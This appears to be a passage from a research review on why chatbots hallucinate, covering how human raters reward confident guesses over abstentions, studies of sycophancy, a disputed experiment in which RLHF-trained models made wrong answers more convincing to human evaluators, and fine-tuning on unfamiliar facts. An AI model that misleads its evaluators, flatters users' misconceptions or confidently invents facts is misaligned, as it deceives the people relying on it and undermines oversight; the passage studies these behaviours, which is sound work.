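Evaluations could cause hallucinations indirectly, by influencing which model a developer releases. A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest accuracy will tend to pick a version that guesses, even if every rater during training preferred honest abstentions. Benchmark scores are not training rewards, however, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer the indirect pressure from the benchmarks that companies publish, and don't measure how often a company has rejected a more cautious version because of its scores.

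In RLHF, the reward for an abstention is whatever the raters' choices make it. Their choices imply a threshold of their own, which one can calculate from the rewards for true answers, r_true, and false ones, r_false, with "I don't know" set at 0:

t = −r_false / (r_true − r_false)

In the earlier birthday example, raters who caught half of the false dates set the threshold t at 0, the same as right-or-wrong grading. Raters who caught 30 percent did worse than any of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks because their t fell below 0.

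The argument about benchmarks therefore carries over to RLHF only if raters score abstentions about as low as errors, or lower. Of the ten benchmarks, WildBench is the most like a preference reward, because it scores how helpful a whole reply is. Under its instructions, a flawed answer could score higher than an honest abstention. But those instructions are for a grading model, and human raters may behave differently. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility about the limits of one's knowledge, which should have raised the level of confidence above which guessing earns more reward than abstaining.

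InstructGPT's results are compatible with a low threshold. On the questions about common misconceptions, reinforcement learning reduced both uninformative answers and false ones. Right-or-wrong grading would encourage both changes, since it favours a true answer over a false one and any answer over none. But raters who disliked evasive replies to questions with well-known answers would have had the same effect, so we can't infer the threshold for obscure facts from these results.

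The mathematics applies directly when developers replace raters with an answer key. A reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else never favours abstention, even though every score is based on the truth. On this view, the source of truth that OpenAI lacked in 2022 would make correct answers more common, but a model would still guess at birthdays it had never learned unless the reward also scored a wrong date lower than "I don't know".

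## Do human raters reward false answers?

In the birthday example, whether guessing was the better strategy depended on how often raters rejected a false date, and that rate was an assumption. Studies of real raters can replace the assumption with measurements. They also show that a rater may prefer a false answer to an honest "I don't know" because they miss the error, because they favour a confident tone, or because they suspect the answer is wrong but still like it better than no answer.

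Developers need to know which of these is happening. More time or an answer key would help raters who miss errors, but would do little for raters who doubt an answer and still prefer it to an abstention.

Several of the best-known studies date from 2023 and used models that are weak by current standards. The way people judge answers probably changes more slowly than the models do, but newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters may now catch a different share of the errors.

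### Missed errors and assertive wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how often crowdworkers notice factual errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five models. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model either to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, or to write authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked each answer for factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers also checked a subset of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

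| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error | Largest share crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the first figure by the second, which assumes that every error crowdworkers marked was real, so the true shares may be lower. Crowdworkers therefore caught at most about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers. In the birthday example, guessing was always rewarded more than abstaining when raters caught fewer than half of the false dates. The measured rate is well below half, although these crowdworkers were marking errors rather than choosing between an answer and an abstention.

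The effect of tone is less certain than the overall failure to notice errors. Hosking and colleagues based their figures on roughly 60 answers for each tone, so the gap between 20.3 and 24.6 percent is only two or three answers. They also acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most.

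A further test suggests how tone could have this effect. The researchers showed some crowdworkers answers that the same model had written for different prompts. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements, yet crowdworkers marked them as factually wrong more often. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. Similarly, a confident tone may make raters less likely to mark an answer as wrong.

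Crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness and overall quality also rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. People may like assertive answers, or good answers may seem more assertive to them. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways too.

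Wording also affects whether people act on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96 percent of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 64 percent when it began "I'm fairly certain it's" and 4 percent when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Relying on confident wording is sensible if the model is well calibrated, but a problem when training makes the model sound surer without making it more accurate.

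### Agreement with the user's mistakes

A false answer may also win because it repeats what the user already believes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

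P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( Σ_i α_i φ_i )

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i than answer B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight α_i measures how much the feature matters to raters. The formula predicted 71 percent of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. (A preference model is another name for a reward model.)

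Raters in this dataset preferred answers that agreed with the user, and agreement was consistently among the features that best predicted their choices. The preference was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also preferred truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a harder case with 266 popular misconceptions. In each prompt, the user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One reply agreed persuasively, one corrected the user without explanation, and one corrected the user and explained why. To make the false replies convincing, they picked the best of 4,096 attempts.

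The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive false reply above the bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45 percent of the time. Both corrections were true, so the explanation accounted for the difference in their scores. An abstention, like the bare correction, is short and gives the reader little.

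Crowdworkers also tended to choose the correction with an explanation over the false reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and were not the users who held the mistaken belief. This part of the study therefore tests whether outsiders can spot a persuasive falsehood, and doesn't show that people like hearing their own views repeated.

The preference model favoured truth, but much more weakly than it could have. When the researchers used it to choose among 4,096 replies from a model told to agree with users, about 75 percent of the chosen replies still endorsed the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced that to about 25 percent.

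In another test, users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the model often analysed it without correcting them, even though it could name the real author when asked. This error became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but less common when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model. The model also made such errors before reinforcement learning, so raters can't be the only cause.

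Agreement is often correct, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they examined three sets of human preferences, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had used. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The grader matched human labels on about 92 percent of the examples the researchers checked. They then calculated:

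margin = P(preferred answer agrees more) − P(preferred answer agrees less)

In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one in 35.5 percent of pairs and less in 24.9 percent, a margin of 10.6 points. The other pairs were ties. The table shows how the margin varied by type of claim. In Chatbot Arena, ordinary users vote on answers from competing models. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and is meant to capture a range of values.

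| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' apparent preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the idea that models learn flattery simply because raters generally like it. The large differences between datasets also suggest that the choice of raters and instructions strongly affects this preference. But if most users in the data are right, a reward model may still learn to score agreement highly in general, including when a user is wrong.

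Developers now also use AI models as raters, which have their own biases. In the same paper, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning against an AI judge. Some of the judge's instructions emphasised a value such as empathy or supportiveness, and matching instructions played it down. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the one trained with the played-down values. This shows that an AI rater's instructions can teach a model to agree too readily. It doesn't show that they usually do, because the researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to make the judge favour agreement, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

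Users may not notice the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which participants trusted flattering models more and rated them as less biased.

### Whether raters' mistakes cancel out

Collecting more comparisons would not correct mistakes that many raters share, and Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that raters do share some. They had several crowdworkers mark each answer and used the most common mark, but this still caught few of the errors.

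Taking a majority vote among raters can make them less likely to catch an error. Suppose each rater independently catches a false date 30 percent of the time. A majority of five raters will catch it only 16 percent of the time, because at least three of them have to notice. If each rater catches it 70 percent of the time, a majority will catch it 84 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences to reduce flattery, but this works only where most raters recognise the truth.

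Some raters also contradict themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same exchange more than once. In 20 percent of such pairs in the PRISM dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Because this difference was systematic, collecting more ratings from the same people would not have corrected it. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of the prompts.

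These ratings mostly concern values and harm rather than facts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people may have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. But a rater who doesn't know when Kalai was born is in a similar position to someone with no real opinion, and has to choose between two dates on some basis other than knowledge.

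### A disputed experiment on persuasive errors

Raters might miss more errors after training than before, if the model learns which errors they overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Other researchers later found serious problems with the training, and the two groups still disagree about what the experiment shows.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers first trained 7-billion-parameter models on example answers and then applied reinforcement learning.

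The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that people also checked code with a few simple tests.

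35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. The readers had the story and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
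|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it missed. In the reading task, readers approved about two thirds of the wrong answers after the model's training, compared with the half they would have approved by tossing a coin.

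The evaluators were as careful as before, but the wrong answers had changed. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later code and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, an argument might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the few tests the programmers wrote.

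Researchers who began their work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley tried to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000 and the model could have processed about 4,000. When the researchers used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it classified most of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the story, so they could score only whether the argument sounded right.

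A model in that position can do little better than guess. When the critics reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B for 88.5 percent of the questions.

The critics then repeated the reading task with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. The reward model's instructions included marks showing which quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original experiment.

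To test the effect of the missing stories, they put the shortened versions back into the new set-up. Accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, but it did not fall as the reward rose, which had happened when they reran the original code. The missing stories therefore explain much of the lost accuracy, and the newer model, the added reasoning or some smaller change probably explains the rest.

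Wen and colleagues replied that popular reinforcement learning software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones, even if the leading laboratories have it. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They stand by the experiment as an illustration of unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. The critics answered that the paper had not mentioned these choices, and that judges in the earlier study it drew on had other help in checking the arguments.

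The critics are right that the original experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF on a reading task, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would let it read them. Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as standard practice, and a reader of the paper could not have known that the model was not given the stories.

But the rerun does not overturn the human results, because the critics did not repeat the human study and so can't say whether people found the new model's remaining errors more convincing. A model can become more accurate overall while its mistakes become harder to spot. The critics also reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the code had cut about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. They don't dispute that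 training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

The flaw also makes the experiment more like the birthday question than its designers intended, because the model usually lacked the facts it needed and the reward model never had them. Training under those conditions produced more persuasive falsehoods. However, the model always had to pick one of the two answers, so the experiment can't show whether it would have learned to invent an answer if it had been allowed to abstain.

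### Preferring a wrong answer to none

Hosking and colleagues found an early sign that people dislike abstentions. They asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers and another group to score the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A refusal lowered the score more than any other error, and much more than a factual error.

Two details weaken the comparison. Crowdworkers missed most factual errors, so those errors couldn't lower the scores they gave. The refusals also included declining to write a summary or a product description, which is different from admitting ignorance of a fact.

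Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the choice more directly in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. In February 2026 they showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with answers written in advance by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were correct, and others were believable falsehoods that the models had produced on request. Four of the five groups of participants also saw refusals, either without a reason ("I'm unable to answer that question") or with the explanation that the system had found too little or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

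| Refusals shown | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 of 18, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 of 18, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People in every group were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, though they did not fully believe the false answers. In the group that saw no refusals, participants rated correct answers 3.98 out of 5 for accuracy and false ones 3.06. But a score near the middle of the scale suggests doubt more than recognition of the error, so they may have been satisfied partly because they missed it.

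If a developer used these ratings as the reward, a model would score higher by guessing than by refusing, even when its guess was certain to be wrong. A false answer would earn about 1.8 points more than a bare refusal, and about 1.1 points more than a refusal with a short explanation if refusals were rare. When refusals were twice as common, adding an explanation made no reliable difference.

The choice of questions probably made refusals look worse than they would in the cases that matter most. Nahar and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA and left out obscure topics. One question was whether lawyers in the US can lie on a client's behalf. People can reasonably expect an answer to that, so a refusal looks like a failure, but they might accept "I don't know" if they asked about Kalai's birthday. Participants also had no stake in the answers, and someone who had acted on a false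 answer might be far less satisfied with it.

Despite these low scores for individual refusals, the groups did not differ detectably in their overall ratings of the system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Wei Xing had predicted that users would abandon a chatbot that declined 30 percent of their questions. The system in this study declined up to 22 percent and overall ratings held up, but a session of about 17 minutes can't show whether people would come back. Participants with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused, by 0.41 points out of 5.

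RLHF usually collects judgements of single answers, which would reflect raters' irritation at each refusal but not their unchanged opinion of the system. A developer who asked raters to judge a whole series of answers might get a reward that penalizes abstentions less. However, participants rated a system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did.

### How to measure the effect on a trained model

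Missed errors are the best documented of the three failures. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed them, and the paid readers in Wen and colleagues' study approved more than 40 percent of the wrong answers the model gave before reinforcement learning, so the dispute over that training doesn't affect this figure. There is less evidence on confidence. Assertive wording seems to hide errors, but no study here separates that effect from a preference for confident answers that raters would have even if they knew the truth. People clearly dislike it when a model refuses to answer ordinary questions, but it is less clear how they judge a model that admits it doesn't know an obscure fact.

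None of these results shows how many of a chatbot's false answers come from each failure. To find out, researchers could start with one demonstration-trained model and have it write several replies to each of a large set of factual questions, including abstentions. They would then collect comparisons of the same replies under four conditions and train a separate reward model and chatbot on each set:

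| How the comparisons are made | What the condition removes |
|---|---|
| Raters choose as they normally would | Nothing |
| An editor first rewrites every reply in the same neutral tone | The effect of confident wording |
| Raters see the verified answer before they choose | Missed errors |
| As in the previous row, but a fixed rule ranks abstentions below true answers and above false ones | Missed errors and the dislike of abstentions |

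In the second condition, the researchers would also have to rewrite new replies in the same way before the reward model scored them. Otherwise the chatbot could drift back towards a confident tone that the reward model had never learned to score. They would keep the rest of the training the same and repeat each run to see how much the results varied by chance.

They would then ask all four chatbots new questions without web search and count correct answers, errors and abstentions. Half the questions should cover facts that the starting model can recall, and the other half facts as obscure as Kalai's birthday. If showing raters the verified answer sharply reduced the number of invented birthdays, errors that raters missed would be a major cause. If the number fell only when the fixed rule replaced the raters, the raters had been choosing answers they knew to be false over "I don't know".

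## Does training on unfamiliar facts make a model guess?

Gao, Goldberg and Schulman expected reinforcement learning to correct the guessing that models learn from demonstrations, but it can do so only if the model has some internal signal of whether it knows an answer. Without that signal, the model would have to treat a question about Kalai's birthday the same way as one about Einstein's.

### Signs of knowledge in pretrained models

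*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, found that models that had only been pretrained could learn to predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly. The researchers had a 52-billion-parameter model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times, then used the results to train it to predict, from the question alone, whether it would be right. In pairs of new questions, where the model could usually answer one but not the other, it gave the one it could usually answer a higher chance of being answered correctly 86 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

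The skill carried over to most other tasks only weakly, unless the researchers trained the model on more kinds of task:

| Task | Correct rankings after training on trivia only | After training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Completing a story | 61% | 85% |
| Writing Python functions | 69% | 88% |
| Mathematical word problems | 62% | 75% |

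A model may predict its own successes partly by judging how hard a question is for any model. The researchers therefore compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other model's, so its predictions depended at least partly on what that particular model knew.

They also found a bias against rejecting every option. When they replaced the last choice in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and the largest model picked the new option too rarely even after seeing examples. This model had not been trained on human-written demonstrations, so that training can't be the only reason models prefer to give some answer.

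### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) later located part of the mechanism in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, or features. Some features were active almost only on names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only on names it couldn't.

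The researchers had found these features in the pretrained version, but changing them also altered the behaviour of the chat version. When they amplified the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Amplifying the "known" feature made it invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models. Chat training seems to have linked an existing ability to recognise names with a new behaviour, declining to answer.

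Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. In any chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names or known answers suppress them. Michael Jordan's name suppresses them, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, the model apologised and said it had no record of such a person. It named a seemingly random sport when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features. It also named a sport, pickleball, when they removed the chat format and gave it the start of a sentence about which sport Batkin plays.

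The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had partly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model refused to answer. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. A question about Kalai's birthday could easily produce the same error as the Karpathy question, because a model may have seen the name on many papers but never the date.

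Anthropic warned that these case studies give only a partial explanation. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get clear effects. Activating the "unknown name" features also did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan.

### Where the signs are weak

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, from late 2026, trained simple classifiers to use a model's internal activity just before it answered to predict whether it knew the answer. Given one question the model knew and one it had failed in all eight attempts, the classifier ranked them correctly 95 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 92 percent for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, and 89 percent for one with 31 billion. Ranking by question length or by the popularity of the subject was correct at most 60 percent of the time. But the test left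 out partly known facts, which are harder to classify, and three models are too few to establish that accuracy falls as models get larger.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared such classifiers with simpler predictors. A classifier that used internal activity predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best prediction from the prompt and the question's category, but 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Both differences were within the noise. Internal activity did reveal whether a model was about to refuse or invent an answer. The paper's explanation is that refusal depends on the model itself, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it.

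The model's visible output may contain much of the same information as its internal activity. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding internal activity to a detector that already used information from the output improved its rankings by less than half a percentage point on one task and by 3 to 6 points on multiple-choice questions. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the written answer matched or beat classifiers that used internal activity. It also showed that carelessly labeling answers as right or wrong can make a classifier look better than it is.

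These comparisons weaken the claim that models contain much more factual knowledge than their answers show. They are less of a problem for training, since a model can learn to abstain using any available clue, including how hard the question looks. Obscure facts remain difficult. A model may learn that it usually gets researchers' birthdays wrong and still be unable to pick out the few it can answer correctly.

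Some errors do not come from missing facts, so even a perfect way to tell which facts a model knows would not catch them. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, models from four developers gave wrong answers between 3.6 and 36.4 percent of the time.

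### Teaching a model facts it did not know

To test the claim about demonstrations, researchers first have to find out which facts a model has already learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, using short questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They put each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of four examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

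| Category | Result of the attempts | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer was always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer was sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only randomly sampled answers were ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | No attempt was right | 36% |

The team then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, always paired with the true answer. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and its accuracy was lower when the training set contained more unknown facts.

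A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6 percent once the model has learned all the known examples, and about 36.4 percent once it has learned the unknown ones too.

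The model also became less accurate on facts it had known well. A version trained only on unknown facts answered 96 percent of the highly known test questions correctly at its best point, but only 56 percent after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on seven types of question that were absent from the training data. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned more generally to give answers with no basis in its knowledge.

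However, the models in these runs answered every question, so they could not have started guessing more often. The experiment measured how often they got known facts wrong, whereas Schulman's example concerned a film title the model had never learned.

### Interference between similar names

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters and again found that accuracy fell. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

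They then tested whether a habit of guessing could explain the loss. They trained the model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally new to the model, and it learned both completely, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases.

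Learning 10,000 such facts lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 10.3 points when the facts used invented names and by 2.1 points when they used codes. Learning a million facts lowered it by 39 points with names and by at most 4 with codes. Names with one or two pieces replaced by code caused drops between those for full names and codes. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the main cause was interference, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece.

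They summarised the mechanism in a formula:

chance of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η · √(S / d)) )

Here m is the right answer's lead over its closest rival before training, η is the size of each training step, and d is the size of the model's internal representation. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the stored name, and g is a decreasing function. At the same overlap, learning 100 times as many facts disturbs a stored fact ten times as much. The formula is meant as a rough guide to which conditions cause more forgetting, not to exactly how much they cause.

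The remedies fit this account. Training only the model's attention layers, which pass information between words, kept accuracy on known facts at 93 percent, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy's answers cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2 and still let it learn the new facts.

Interference may also depend on how unfamiliar facts are distributed. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a Huawei study, used controlled biographies and found that models made more errors when every example of one type of fact was new. This mattered more than the overall share of new facts. Learning the new facts weakened the model's attention to the names in a question, and adding a few known facts late in training largely restored it.

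Kaplan and colleagues make a strong case that interference causes most of the lost accuracy on known facts. Their evidence that the model didn't learn to guess about unknown facts is weaker, because they tested it only on questions it had answered correctly before. The model may also have learned to guess about codes but not about ordinary names.

### How the labels on unfamiliar questions shape later guesses

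Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this guessing directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that a model can't easily learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it learns the pattern of replies that gives the lowest penalty across all of them. When it is later asked an unfamiliar question, it uses that pattern.

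Researchers trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first copy's training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model spread its guesses over all four letters and the second divided them between B and C.

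The researchers then trained three models on trivia questions, changing only where the data contained "I don't know":

- With true answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, it abstained more and more instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

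Placing abstentions at random closely resembles what happens when a demonstrator can't tell which facts the model has learned. The second and third models were trained on equally many abstentions, but only the second learned when to use them. This result is the most direct support for Gao's argument, though it comes from one small model and short answers. It shows that the labels determine whether guessing continues. It doesn't show that demonstrations create guessing, because a pretrained model also guesses when prompted with a few examples.

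Gekhman and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". Their results imply these shares of all test questions:

| Label on unknown facts | Training stopped | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | At the best point | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| True answer | After 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | At the best point | 36% | 22% | 41% |
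| "I don't know" | After 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

Relabelling removed more than 60 percent of the errors but also reduced correct answers by 4 to 7 points. It stopped the remaining answers from becoming less accurate with longer training.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models trained to predict whether an answer was true. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were true, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, including false ones. When they were all false, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores. So a reward model can also guess, and if its guesses are too high, it will reward a chatbot for making things up. With a more cautious reward model, reinforcement learning reduced false claims in biographies and plot summaries more effectively.

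### Replacing human-written answers with the model's own

If unfamiliar facts in demonstrations cause errors, a model should make fewer of them after training on answers it wrote itself. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested this on biographies with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model wrote one set of training biographies on its own and another with access to retrieved documents, which made the second set much more accurate.

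The model was less accurate after training on the biographies written with documents, the more accurate set, than after training on its own. An automated checker found that 35.7 percent of its claims were correct, compared with 37.9 percent. This small gap became much larger in preference training, where the researchers marked the biographies written with documents as better than the model's own. The share of correct claims fell to 23.5 percent, and each biography contained about 35 false claims, compared with 22 from the original model.

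They then moved to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3,200 varied requests with human-written answers. For requests that called for facts, they replaced the human answers with ones the pretrained model had written, and kept the human answers for everything else. The table shows the results for biographies of 183 people:

| Source of the training answers | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct |
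|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| People | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| The model for factual requests, people for the rest | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |

The replacement removed about seven false claims and about one correct claim per biography, and the model followed instructions as well as before. The share of correct claims also rose from 38.6 to 41.4 percent on a second set of factual requests, but it did not improve on a third.

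This is the best test here of ordinary human-written demonstrations, but it changed more than the facts. People may write in more detail than a pretrained model does, and a model that copies them has to make more claims about things it barely knows. Lin and colleagues saw this effect in the next stage, when they trained the model on preferences for helpful answers. Its answers grew longer, and false claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography.

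### Whether short questions resemble real training data

Most of the controlled experiments use thousands of short factual questions, while developers train chatbots on a mixture of essays, code, conversation and advice. Other AI models also write many of today's demonstrations, so any mismatch in knowledge is often between the chatbot and another model.

The two effects may also differ in how much they depend on repetition. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, unknown facts did little harm until the model had trained on them many times, so a developer who stops training early may avoid most of the damage to known facts. The pattern Kang and colleagues found could still appear, because a model can learn what kind of reply to give to an unfamiliar question without memorising any of the answers.

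Kaplan and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a more realistic set of 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction data. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below its starting level. This is about half the drop in their main experiment, and it again measures how much the model forgot, not whether it made up facts.

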